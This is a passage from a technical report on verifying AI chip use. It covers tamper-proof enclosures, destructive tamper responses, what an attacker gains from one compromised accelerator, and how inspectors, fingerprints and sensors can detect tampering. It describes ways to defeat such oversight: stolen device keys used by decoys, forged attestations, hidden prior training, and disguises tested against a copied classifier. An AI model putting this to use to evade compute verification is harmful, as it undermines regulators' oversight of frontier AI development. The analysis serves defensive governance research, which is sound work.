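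This argument depends more on the cameras than on the seals. If each seal took five minutes to defeat, 40 people could defeat 100,000 in about five weeks of normal working hours. The cameras would have to catch these people, and the owner may control the cameras. Seals are therefore most useful where the owner can't choose when inspectors come or tamper with the inspectors' records.

A PUF enclosure can also serve as a seal that an inspector can check remotely. If the device can still sign a fresh challenge with a key derived from its cover, the cover is probably intact. A missing signature would be a reason to investigate, although an ordinary fault could also cause it.

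### Heat, cables and repairs

Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. IBM rated the 4765, a successor to the 4758, only for operating temperatures from 10 to 35 °C. A barrier between an accelerator and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the barrier also surrounds the cooler, air or liquid has to pass through the barrier to carry the heat out.

Air cooling requires holes in the barrier, which an attacker could use. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside, and sensing the foam's shape by radio. Liquid cooling needs only pipes, which could pass through the barrier or form a closed loop inside it that transfers heat to a second loop outside. It would also remove many of the fans that can confuse radio sensors. The published prototypes enclosed circuit boards and ordinary servers, so they don't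 show whether any of this works.

Every cable that leaves the enclosure makes another opening and exposes the data it carries. Encryption can protect the data, at some cost. An H100 can exchange about 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring accelerators. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 operations, and the chip can perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations a second. The share of its computing power that encryption would use is therefore

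(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3.4%

Encrypting only the slower connection to the wider network would take about 0.5%. These figures are rough, and dedicated circuits could do the work more efficiently. Cables therefore seem easier to manage than heat.

Repairs are harder to plan for. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days. That rate is equivalent to about one interruption a year for every five accelerators. Many interruptions can be fixed with a restart or a software change, without touching the hardware. But if only one in ten required opening an enclosure, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need about 2,000 openings a year.

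Each time someone opens an enclosure, an attacker may get a chance to tamper with the contents, as with maintenance visits to early bank devices. The safest policy is never to reopen the enclosure, but then a single failed part can make everything inside useless.

### Enclosing a chip, a tray or a rack

Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators in 18 trays of four. The table compares three possible enclosures. The last column uses the same assumption as the example above, that each accelerator independently has a 2% chance per year of needing a repair that requires opening the enclosure.

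| Enclosure | Accelerators exposed by one breach | What remains outside | Chance of a year without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | Host processor, host memory, power supply | 98% |
| Tray | 4 | Links to other trays, cooling supply | 92% |
| Rack | 72 | Links to other racks, cooling supply | 23% |

The rack's true figure would be even lower, because switches, pumps and power supplies also fail. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing spare accelerators so that a rack can keep running after several failures. If 2% of accelerators failed each year, about six of the 72 would fail over four years. Petrie and Aarne think spares would work better in the NVL72, where all the accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where each chip passes data to its neighbours and one failure disrupts the routes.

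Enclosing only the chip limits the damage from a breach and can protect the chip from early in the supply chain. However, it would not stop memory interposers, which attack the host's memory, and it would leave the voltage regulators within reach of someone trying to inject a fault. A tray that enclosed both the host and its accelerators would protect all of these parts.

A rack enclosure is the easiest to fit to existing equipment, since racks come in standard sizes and the design doesn't depend on a particular chip. It also encloses the fastest links between accelerators. But an owner with 100,000 accelerators would need to breach only about 1,400 racks to reach them all, compared with 25,000 trays or 100,000 chips. The rack's larger surface also leaves more room for flaws.

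Enclosing the whole tray seems the best compromise for attestation, because the enclosure covers the host and a single breach would not expose many accelerators. Petrie and Aarne favour combining layers. An outer enclosure can make it hard to bring a focused ion beam or a laser microscope near the chip, and a smaller enclosure around each chip would still protect it if somebody opened the tray.

TamperSec, which develops enclosures for AI hardware, claims its product prevents even nanometre-sized changes to AI chips. The claim comes from a job advert that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong, so it describes the company's aims rather than a test result.

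### Erasing a key or disabling the chip

The right response to a breach depends on what the regulator wants to protect. For location checks and attestation, erasing the device key may be enough. The accelerator can still compute, but it can no longer prove its identity, and the attacker has no key to copy.

For offline licensing, erasing the device key achieves little, because the owner wants the computing power and doesn't need the chip to report anything. One solution is to encrypt something the accelerator needs to run, such as its firmware, using a key derived from the enclosure. Breaking the enclosure would then make the firmware unreadable. But Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who obtained the firmware once, perhaps from a dishonest employee at the manufacturer, could use it to unlock every device.

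The alternative is to damage the chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

- A store of electric charge could send a damaging voltage through the chip. This needs no change to the chip itself, so it could protect existing models.
- The chip could contain many tiny elements that a high voltage changes permanently, and refuse to work once they have changed. The maker would have to include them in the design.
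- A reactive material could burn out critical parts. This is the most experimental option.

A talk at the Security BSides Las Vegas conference, *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), reported tests of small explosive charges on an older Nvidia GPU. Four of the eight tests clearly destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The speaker argued that a well-designed unit would be reliable, but acknowledged that users would need permits, trained staff and safe ways to ship and dispose of the hardware. Electrical damage would avoid most of these problems and seems far more realistic for a data centre.

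### A thousand false alarms a year

If each enclosure had a 1% chance per year of raising a false alarm, 100,000 enclosures would produce about 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. If an alarm only erases a key, the accelerator still works, but someone trusted has to inspect the device and install a new key.

If the tamper response destroys the chip and each enclosure holds one accelerator, the owner loses 1,000 working accelerators a year to false alarms. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would cost $30 million, not counting interrupted training runs. Enclosing whole racks instead would not reduce the expected loss if the false-alarm rate per enclosure stayed the same, because each of the about 14 false alarms a year would destroy 72 accelerators.

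Some days could also be much worse than the average of three a day. A cooling failure could heat thousands of enclosures at once, and an earthquake could shake all of them. If the sensors mistook either for an attack, the owner might lose a large part of the cluster in minutes. A saboteur could try to provoke the same response, which would give a government reason to refuse foreign chips with such a mechanism.

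False alarms also make real ones less informative. If the owner tampered with ten enclosures in a year and all ten raised alarms, only 10 of 1,010 alarms, or about 1%, would be genuine. The owner could plausibly blame any of those ten on a faulty sensor.

For 100,000 single-accelerator enclosures to average one false destruction a year, the annual rate per enclosure would have to fall from 1% to 0.001%. Designers could require two sensors to agree before the device destroys anything, but then an attacker who set off only one sensor would not trigger the response. Petrie and Aarne instead propose a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that disabling one doesn't defeat the system. The sensors' false-alarm rates would then add up, so ten sensors with a 0.1% annual rate each would together produce about 1%.

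A staged response could let an owner recover from most false alarms. At the first alarm, the device would erase its keys and stop computing, and it would destroy itself only if another sensor confirmed the breach. However, an attacker who reached the disabling circuit before that confirmation could keep a working accelerator.

A destructive response would not necessarily deter a rich attacker either. If one attempt in 20 succeeded and each attempt cost one $30,000 accelerator, a success would cost about $600,000 in hardware on average. That would be far too much to pay to free a single accelerator, but a state might pay it for a key or a method that worked on many.

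## What an attacker gains from one tampered chip

A state might spend $600,000 to open one well-protected accelerator, and what it gains depends on what the regulator was using that accelerator for. Suppose an attacker fully compromises one chip, so that they can read its device key, run any firmware on it and make it sign any statement, while every other chip works as intended. This is almost no help to an owner who wants to train a frontier model without permission, but it may be enough for a thief to copy a finished model.

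### One chip and a frontier training run

A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as O'Gara and colleagues note. An H100 can do perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, about 40% of its theoretical maximum. Training such a model on one chip would take

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds

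or about 2.9 million days. That is some 7,900 years on one chip, or 100 days on 29,000 chips.

An owner could use fewer chips and wait longer, but only until the chips go out of date. Petrie and Aarne estimate from data by the research institute Epoch AI that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one appears. An owner who spent that whole period on one training run would still need 2,000 to 2,900 H100s.

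### Licensing: one chip runs free

If an attacker disables the licence check on one H100, the chip can run without permission for as long as it lasts. The attacker gains only that chip's computation, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations a year, provided that each licence works on a single chip. To ensure this, O'Gara and colleagues describe a method in which the regulator writes the chip's identity number into the licence before signing it, so other chips reject it. The licence also carries a serial number, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it used, which stops the owner from reusing an old licence.

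Petrie's small security blocks are stricter, because each generates a random 128-bit number and accepts only a recent licence that matches it. Even if an attacker had kept 36 trillion earlier licences, the chance that any of them matched a new number would be about 10^-25. A chip freed by tampering also contains no secret for making new licences.

A regulator would undo this protection if, for convenience, it sent one licence to each server and let one chip pass the permission on to the others. An attacker who compromised that chip could then unlock every chip in the server.

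### Metering: false counts and false histories

If the regulator adds up the readings from all meters, one tampered meter can hide only its own chip's work. In a training run on 29,000 H100s, one meter reading zero would lower the total by about 0.003%.

Petrie and Aarne propose a method that, unlike a simple total, shows which operations went into which model. It relies on an interlock, a component that all data must pass through to enter or leave an accelerator. Each interlock keeps a log with a separate entry for every accelerator whose work could have influenced the data it holds. When it sends data, it also sends the log. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own log, and where both logs list the same accelerator, it keeps the higher count.

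The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, B's total would be 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations. Even with entries for a million accelerators, the log would take only about 30 megabytes.

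But with this method, an interlock certifies other chips' work as well as its own. A compromised interlock could export a finished model with a log that listed only its own accelerator, hiding the work of the other 28,999. Their interlocks would still hold accurate logs, so a regulator would notice the discrepancy by comparing the logs, but not by reading only the certificate attached to the model.

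A compromised interlock could also hide work done earlier. If the rules stop every run at 10^26 operations, an owner might save the unfinished model and load it into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore delay the loading of large amounts of outside data unless an auditor explained it. They calculate that with a three-month delay, an owner would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 operations this way. If a compromised interlock left the saved model out of its log, the owner would avoid the delay.

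One interlock is enough for this because the saved model has to enter only once per run. A model with 100 billion weights takes about 200 gigabytes, which even a slow connection can carry in a few hours. By contrast, the hidden links between pods described earlier need a fast bridge in every pod.

### Location: the decoy

A location check times a chip's reply to a challenge. If the round trip takes a time *t* and *v* is the highest possible signal speed, the distance *d* to the sender of the reply satisfies

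d ≤ v × t / 2

According to IAPS, signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, compared with 300 km in a vacuum. If the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 400 km if the signals travelled by fibre, and within 600 km however they travelled. The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to compute its signature, which can only make the limit looser.

A regulator that assumes signals travel at fibre speed gets a smaller circle, but an owner might beat that assumption with a radio or satellite link. No owner can beat the speed of light in a vacuum, but ordinary internet traffic is much slower, so a regulator using that limit could not rule out that many honest chips were too far away. IAPS tried the calculation on real delays and thought this might happen in more than half of cases.

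The response time to a landmark's challenge limits how far away the signer can be. The regulator assumes that the signer is the chip, because only the chip should have the device key. Suppose an owner extracts the key from an H100 registered in Singapore, copies it to an ordinary computer in the same data centre and ships the H100 to Shanghai. The computer signs each challenge as quickly as the chip used to. The landmark correctly calculates that the key is in or near Singapore, so the regulator wrongly concludes that the chip is there too.

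Without the key, the decoy would have to forward every challenge to Shanghai and wait for the chip to sign it. The extra 7,600 km would add at least 25 milliseconds, or 38 over fibre. On a stable network, a landmark can detect much shorter relays. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to check chips over 5G mobile networks, reports a simulation in which honest replies varied by only 2.6 milliseconds and every reply relayed from 300 km away arrived too late. If the owner has stolen the key, the decoy can sign challenges itself, so there is no relay delay to detect.

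However, each key hides only one chip, because the landmark addresses its challenge to a particular device and the decoy can answer only for the device whose key it has. A smuggler who wanted to move 29,000 chips would need 29,000 keys, unless the regulator checked only one chip per server or site and assumed that the others were still beside it.

Smugglers have allegedly used decoys already, though without any cryptography. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that those involved in the scheme illegally shipped servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

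Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use serial numbers for a quick check and then request an attestation from a powered-on chip. This would expose a replica that doesn't work, but might miss one that contained a small computer with the genuine chip's key.

Tee and Happel's fingerprints would tie the check to the chip itself. Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order they succeed in depends partly on tiny manufacturing differences. The server sends a new random number each time, which changes the race, so a decoy can't replay an old result. In a test on 24 H200 GPUs, the method identified the right one 98.8% of the time, and 100% of the time when the researchers used the better of two runs.

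The timing is a serious weakness, though, because each run took about 2.9 seconds, while the signal's journey takes milliseconds. If an owner could make the program run just 1% faster, perhaps by raising the chip's clock speed, it would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km, measured along the fibre. Tee and Happel acknowledge this danger and say the method also needs testing against attackers who try to simulate the GPU.

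### Workload attestation: one key and many machines

An attacker who has the key can sign a workload attestation for 29,000 chips as easily as for one, whereas a location check at least limits where the key can be.

Petrie and Aarne describe how two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are trying to produce trustworthy records of training. In EQTY Lab's design, keys in the processor and the GPU sign a record of the software that a machine starts with. They also sign a temporary key, which signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs can use these signatures to check how a developer trained a model. But an attacker with the hardware keys could sign a made-up record of approved code running on approved data and do the real training elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues showed that part of this attack works in practice by presenting a GPU attestation from one computer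 as if it came from another.

A regulator can limit the damage by capping the computation each key can account for at what one chip can perform. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, an H100 can perform about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. If someone used one key to account for a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days, the total would be about 29,000 times what the chip could perform in that time, and the regulator could reject the claim without knowing that the key had been stolen.

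Scher and Thiergart describe a system of "compute accounting" that could enforce such budgets. A data centre's owner declares what each chip has been doing. Inspectors verify the declarations, for instance by repeating part of the work on computers that both sides trust. The owner then argues that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for the data centre to have broken the rules. A stolen key lets the owner give a false account of only one chip's work. To hide a 100-day run on 29,000 registered chips, the owner would need a false account for each.

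Budgets are much less useful when the claim is small. Suppose a developer has to show that a model passed a safety test. A language model needs roughly two operations per weight to process each token (a word or part of a word). If the model has 30 billion weights and the test covers ten million tokens, the test takes

2 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 6 × 10^17 operations

which an H100 could do in 25 minutes at the rate used above. One key could therefore sign a forged result without claiming an implausible amount of work, and the developer could then use the result to justify running the model on thousands of chips. The regulator would have to repeat the test, or at least part of it, to find out.

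Budgets also cover only the machines that the regulator knows about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to help inspectors check a data centre's declarations by collecting evidence of computing work that the owner can't tamper with, but it explicitly excludes undeclared computers. An owner with a secret data centre could do the forbidden training there and provide honest attestations for everything else.

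A false attestation can also weaken other functions, such as licensing. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a regulator could renew licences only after auditors receive evidence that the chips were used within the rules. If the regulator accepted one chip's evidence for a whole cluster, the owner could keep the cluster licensed with a single stolen key, even though every licence check would work correctly.

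### Stealing a model through one device

Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to steal sensitive data, but thousands or millions to get around licensing. The most valuable data on an AI accelerator is usually the model's weights.

A developer that runs its model in someone else's data centre can encrypt the weights and release the decryption key only to devices that pass attestation. If the data centre's operator has compromised one device, that device can still pass attestation, receive the weights and copy them out. Large models are often split across several accelerators, so one accelerator may hold only part of the weights. The operator might then need to forge an attestation for the whole server.

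At one gigabyte per second, an attacker can copy 200 gigabytes of weights in less than four minutes. The developer can revoke the device's key as soon as it discovers the theft, but the attacker will still have the weights.

The thief also avoids the cost of training. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the computing alone would have cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Running the stolen model still requires chips, but far fewer than training it did.

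In the WireTap attack, researchers carried out a similar theft on the test network of the Secret blockchain. They used a forged attestation to join the network and received the seed from which its members derive their shared keys, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The network released the seed because their machine appeared to be a genuine protected one. The researchers recommended that such networks stop accepting arbitrary parties as trusted members. An AI developer could similarly release weights only to data centres it has approved, but this helps only if the approved operators are honest.

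### Learning the rules from one specimen

An attacker can also use a compromised chip to study the mechanism. Petrie and Aarne discuss guarantee processors that would recognise forbidden workloads automatically, using patterns such as memory use and communication between chips. A covert adversary who doesn't know which patterns the processors check for risks being reported if an attempt to disguise a workload fails.

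Copying the classifier from one chip largely removes that risk. The attacker can test disguises on the private copy as often as necessary and use only those that pass. A disguise that passes should work on any chip with the same classifier, without further tampering. The disguise may make training less efficient, but an owner might accept that.

Petrie and Aarne suggest updating the classifier periodically and applying each new version to old usage logs. An owner whose disguise works today might then be caught a year later. This would worry a covert adversary more than an open one. They also doubt that anyone could keep the classifier's logic secret from a state, and note that some agreements would require the parties to publish it.

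### Sabotage

In the cases so far, the attacker wants to do something the regulator or developer forbids. An attacker such as a rival state that tampered with the chip before delivery might instead want to stop the owner from doing legitimate work.

To protect guarantee processors from backdoors, Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting processors from several manufacturers to the same device, running the same instructions on all of them and comparing the results. A backdoor in one would then make the results differ. But they warn that this setup may make it easier for a single compromised processor to sabotage the chip.

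What one compromised processor can do depends on how many processors must approve a workload. If all three must approve, one compromised processor can block every workload. If a single approval is enough, it can let any workload through. If two of the three must approve, it can do neither by itself. A device with only two guarantee processors can't avoid both problems, because its designer has to require either one approval or two.

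Voting protects the decision, but a saboteur could also attack the interlock, which carries all the accelerator's data. In a large training run, a single failed accelerator can interrupt all the others. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions in its Llama 3 run to confirmed hardware issues, so one more failure would not look suspicious. A ten-minute stop on 16,000 chips would waste about 2,700 chip-hours.

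Petrie and Aarne also mention subtle errors that slow development without an obvious cause. They compare these to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. During training, a tampered accelerator could send false gradients, and averaging would spread the error to every copy of the model. It is unclear how much harm one chip could do this way before anyone noticed, since developers watch for sudden changes during training and can go back to an earlier saved version.

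### Who would settle for one chip

Petrie and Aarne set out four threat scenarios, and the value of a single chip is different in each.

In domestic oversight, the adversary is a company that wants to avoid being caught. It can involve only a few trusted employees, because any of them might talk to the authorities. Petrie and Aarne expect it to tamper with a small number of devices that it could plausibly report as lost. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which the operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a company with 100,000 H100s could write off 450 a year without attracting attention. If it secretly kept those 450 running, they would perform about 5.7 × 10^24 operations a year, just over half the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and would take nearly 18 years to reach 10^26.

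When a treaty requires states to prove what they are doing, the adversary is a state that cheats in secret. Petrie and Aarne think such a state could use hundreds of specialists and might even help design the mechanism. It would probably prefer a stolen attestation key or a compromised interlock to thousands of freed chips, because one device leaves inspectors much less to find.

A state that breaks a treaty openly needs large-scale computing power. It might assign thousands of experts to the problem, and the first chip they compromise is mainly something to learn from. In the remaining scenario, theft by outsiders or rogue employees, the thieves may have everything they want once they control one device.

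The table assumes that the attacker has compromised only one chip, together with any interlock or guarantee processor attached to it.

| Function | Direct damage from one chip | When the damage spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | One chip works without permission | One chip's licence also unlocks others |
| Metering | One chip's count is false | The chip also reports other chips' work, or lets in earlier work without recording it |
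| Location verification | One chip moves while a decoy answers for it | The regulator checks one chip and assumes that others are with it |
| Workload attestation | False claims about one chip's work | The regulator accepts claims larger than the chip's budget, or relies on a small claim, such as a test result, to approve work on many chips |
| Protection of model weights | The thief may obtain a complete model | The thief runs the model on other chips or passes it on |

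## Finding tampered chips

A regulator can't rely on a chip's own reports to detect tampering, because altered firmware can produce a normal report and anyone who has the device key can sign one. The regulator has to examine chips physically or compare their reports with evidence that the owner can't easily falsify.

### Random inspection

Inspectors can't examine every chip in a large cluster, so they have to choose some at random. Suppose an owner has tampered with *k* of its *N* chips, inspectors examine *n* of them, and an inspector who examines a tampered chip notices the tampering with probability *d*. The chance of finding at least one is about

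1 − (1 − dk/N)^n

The table applies this to a cluster of 100,000 chips. Its last column assumes that tampering leaves a permanent mark and that inspectors choose a new sample every month.

| Tampered chips | 300 inspections, d = 1 | 300 inspections, d = 0.1 | 300 a month for two years, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.03% | 7% |
| 10 | 3% | 0.3% | 51% |
| 100 | 26% | 3% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 26% | Almost 100% |

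Random inspection works well against violations that need many chips. If an owner freed 29,000 of the 100,000 chips from licensing for a frontier training run, nine perfect inspections would give a 95% chance of finding one. In the hidden-link attack described earlier, 300 inspections would give about a 90% chance of finding one of the 782 bridges. But if an owner tampered with only one chip to copy its key, inspectors would have to examine 95,000 chips for a 95% chance of finding it.

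The proposal to sample AI chips goes back to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip's firmware would save a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory at random moments, about once every ten days, and record a hash of the copy. To detect a training run, an inspector would need only one of the chips used in it. The inspector would read the hash and ask the owner for the training record that led to the hashed weights. If the owner had disabled the firmware to hide the run, the inspector should find the tampering instead.

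If a share *q* of all chips took part in the run, and each has a probability *w* of holding a saved copy, then catching the run with probability *p* requires

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q × w)

inspections. Shavit calculates how many inspections would give a 90% chance of catching a 30-day run. A run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations would occupy about 49,000 H100s at their full theoretical speed. If the world had ten million such chips, inspectors would have to examine about 6,000 a year. For a run the size of GPT-3's (an OpenAI model from 2020, trained with 3.1 × 10^23 operations), they would have to examine 2.4 million, almost a quarter of all the chips. The owner gains little by running for longer on fewer chips, because inspectors then get more rounds. The guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the permitted size, since a copy saved before a run passes the limit doesn't incriminate anyone.

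Shavit estimates that monitoring the whole world for runs of 10^25 operations would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The estimate assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone, so the world has probably passed ten million, and the number of inspectors would have to grow in proportion. Shavit also assumes that each inspector checks at least 1,000 chips a year. That is four or five per working day, which leaves time to read a serial number and a log but not to take a server apart.

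### What inspectors can miss

The value of *d* depends on what the owner did and what the inspectors check. Shavit proposes that inspectors check that the chip's serial number matches the one they asked for, that its log fits the owner's records, and that nobody has physically tampered with the logging. Shavit argues that most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide from such an inspection.

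This is probably still true of probing and circuit editing if inspectors look closely at the package, but not of a memory interposer or a single voltage glitch, which may leave no mark on the chip itself. Inspectors have to examine the whole server to find these attacks, and *d* may be close to zero unless a seal or enclosure has recorded that somebody opened the server.

Inspectors could visit the data centre, or the owner could send the chosen servers to a neutral site. Shavit expects security-conscious owners to prefer the neutral site and would let them remove storage and other sensitive parts first. This would give the owner a legitimate reason to open the server just before the inspection, and time to take out an interposer, so inspectors would need to watch each server from the moment they chose it.

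Inspectors may also be examining the wrong object, such as the replica servers in the Super Micro smuggling case. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The defendants allegedly set up thousands of replicas to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team. Before a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded two men using a hair dryer to move the stickers onto some of the same replicas. One of them, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

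If inspectors had relied on the stickers, *d* would have been zero, and checking more servers would not have helped.

### Chips reported lost or broken

Inspectors can choose only from the chips they know about. Shavit therefore wants an international directory that records who owns each chip from the factory onwards, with updates whenever an owner sells or damages one. Random inspections would also test whether the directory is accurate. If one owner reported that many chips had been lost or destroyed beyond recognition, the inspecting body could investigate.

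A careful owner would falsely report only a few chips as failed. Once the owner writes off a tampered chip, it leaves the pool that inspectors sample from, so random inspections cannot find it. At the replacement rate mentioned earlier, a company with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year. With chance variation alone, that number would usually fall between about 410 and 490, so 30 false reports might not stand out. The rate also depends on the chips' age and cooling, which makes false reports even harder to notice. An owner who only wants to take a chip apart for its key needs just one false report.

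Baker and colleagues propose verifying the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. A regulator could go further with dead chips and ask for the remains of every one. Collecting 450 chips a year is much easier than inspecting a cluster, and an owner who couldn't produce one would have to explain why. But the remains might not show whether somebody had read the key before the chip died.

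### Missed check-ins and duplicate identities

Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections could begin at once if governments allowed them, because inspectors only need to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Remote checks need no such access and can cover every chip every day, but an owner who has extracted a key can fake the answers.

The simplest remote sign of tampering is that a chip stops checking in, but the chip may also be broken, switched off, in transit or in a country where it shouldn't be. If 1% of 100,000 chips were out of service in a given week, the regulator would have 1,000 missing check-ins to explain. It could ignore any gap shorter than a month, but smugglers would then have a month before the regulator started looking.

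Missed check-ins are more useful for choosing which chips to inspect. Suppose ten tampered chips are among the 1,000 silent chips. If inspectors asked to see 300 of the silent chips, they would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one tampered chip or discovering that one was missing, compared with 3% if they chose 300 from the whole cluster. This does not work against an owner who leaves a decoy with a stolen key, because the decoy keeps checking in.

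If the owner uses both the chip and a copy of its key, the signed replies may conflict about where the chip is. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a signed reply in 4 milliseconds, so the signer must be within 600 km. In the same minute, a landmark in Frankfurt gets an equally quick reply signed with the same key. No chip could have sent both, so the regulator knows that somebody has copied the key, but not which reply came from the real chip.

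A chip and its copy in the same city would pass this test. To catch the copy, the regulator could give the chip a new random number at each check-in and ask for it back at the next. If the chip and its copy check in separately, one of them will soon return an old number. A chip that hasn't been copied might also lose the number in a crash, so a mismatch would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of copying.

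The owner can avoid both tests by letting only the decoy or the real chip answer. If the decoy answers from Singapore and the real chip runs in Shanghai without answering, the regulator sees one device in one place. Duplicate detection is most useful when the real chip has to keep reporting, for example because a company uses the chip's key to sign false workload reports on another machine while the chip continues its normal work. Even then, the company could pass the random numbers between the two machines.

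### Recognising a GPU by its fingerprint

A signature can't distinguish a chip from a decoy that holds the chip's key. The fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose instead depend on manufacturing differences in the silicon, which an owner can't copy as a file.

Before selling a chip, the maker would run the fingerprint program on it with a set of random numbers, called seeds, and record the results. Later the regulator would send one of these seeds and compare the new fingerprint with the recorded one. In the race between processing units described earlier, the seed gives each unit a random delay, and each unit records its place. Many rounds produce a long list of numbers, and the distance between two lists *x* and *y* is

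D(x, y) = |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + …

Two runs on the same GPU should give a smaller distance than runs on different GPUs.

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200 GPUs through a cloud provider and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the maker's records and two as later checks. They then matched each check to the closest recorded fingerprint. This gave the 98.8% accuracy mentioned earlier (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Taking the better match from each pair of checks raised accuracy to 100% (98.5% to 100%). In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints, as the defence against replay requires.

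These are good results for a method that needs no new hardware, but 24 GPUs is a small sample. A perfect score in this test is compatible with an error rate of 1.5%, which would mean 1,500 errors per round of checks in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. This comparison is rough because the test measured which of 24 chips a GPU most resembled, while a regulator would check whether a chip matches its own record. Tee and Happel expect that covering more GPUs would require more fingerprints from each. Registration could also become slow, because the regulator can use each seed only once. With eight recorded runs per seed, registering enough seeds for weekly checks over five years would take about 1.7 hours per chip.

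Tee and Happel also say that researchers still need to show that fingerprints stay stable as a chip ages, travels, restarts and changes temperature. Makers might have to record fingerprints under several conditions or correct for the changes. The researchers developed the program by trial and error, without a deep understanding of the chip's internals, which Nvidia keeps secret. This makes it harder to rule out that an owner could simulate the GPU. They suggest creating many different fingerprint programs, so that an owner who had defeated all the known ones might still face a new one. The maker would have to run each program on every chip before sale.

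Timing is still the most serious difficulty, since a 1% change in the 2.9-second run can hide a move of 2,900 km. The owner might not have to speed up the chip, because normal variation between runs could hide the extra delay. To locate a chip to within 100 km of fibre, the regulator would have to know the correct running time to within about 0.03%.

If the regulator instead measured distance with a quick signature and used the fingerprint only to confirm identity, a decoy could sign the quick challenge with the stolen key and forward the slow fingerprint challenge to the real GPU. A practical system would need a much faster fingerprint, or one whose running time the owner couldn't change.

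A fingerprint also identifies only the silicon. It might expose a decoy, but a chip that stayed in place and ran altered firmware could still pass.

### Power meters, network taps and staff

Evidence from outside the chip may contradict its report. Baker and colleagues suggest sensors that record electricity use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions, which a regulator could compare with the work the owner has declared. The regulator might find that the chips took longer or used more power than the declared work required, or that the detailed pattern of the measurements looks wrong.

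The smallest violation that sensors can detect depends on where they are placed. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts, so a meter for the whole site with a 1% error could miss 0.7 megawatts, enough to run 1,000 chips. A sensor on each eight-chip server would make it much easier to notice one chip running at full power while reporting that it is idle, but covering the cluster would take 12,500 sensors. Baker and colleagues accept that using fewer sensors means larger errors. They think external devices are most suitable where a small amount of undeclared computing is not a major concern.

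Power readings are weaker evidence when a chip does forbidden work but reports permitted work that uses about as much electricity. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power and network use, but the data came from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against owners who disguise their work. Ansari also found no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power use alone, so a regulator can't tell how seriously to take an unusual reading.

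Network taps would record a random sample of the data that passes between machines. If an owner claimed that a group of chips was answering users' questions but the chips were exchanging gradients, the recordings might show it. This works only if the data is unencrypted or the owner shares the key. Recording all traffic between accelerators would require redesigned network hardware, and taps farther from the accelerators would capture only part of it.

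None of these instruments would detect a copied device key, because signing a false report on another machine doesn't change the original chip's power use or traffic. A person might reveal the copying, and Baker and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. They point out that tampering requires people to find the weaknesses and do the physical work, and that any of them might talk. The risk of a leak is a strong safeguard against an attack on thousands of chips, but a few trusted specialists may be enough to attack one.

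Combining independent methods helps because the owner has to defeat all of them. Suppose that inspections have a 3% chance of exposing a violation and there is a 30% chance that an insider will report it. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.97 × 0.70) = 32%

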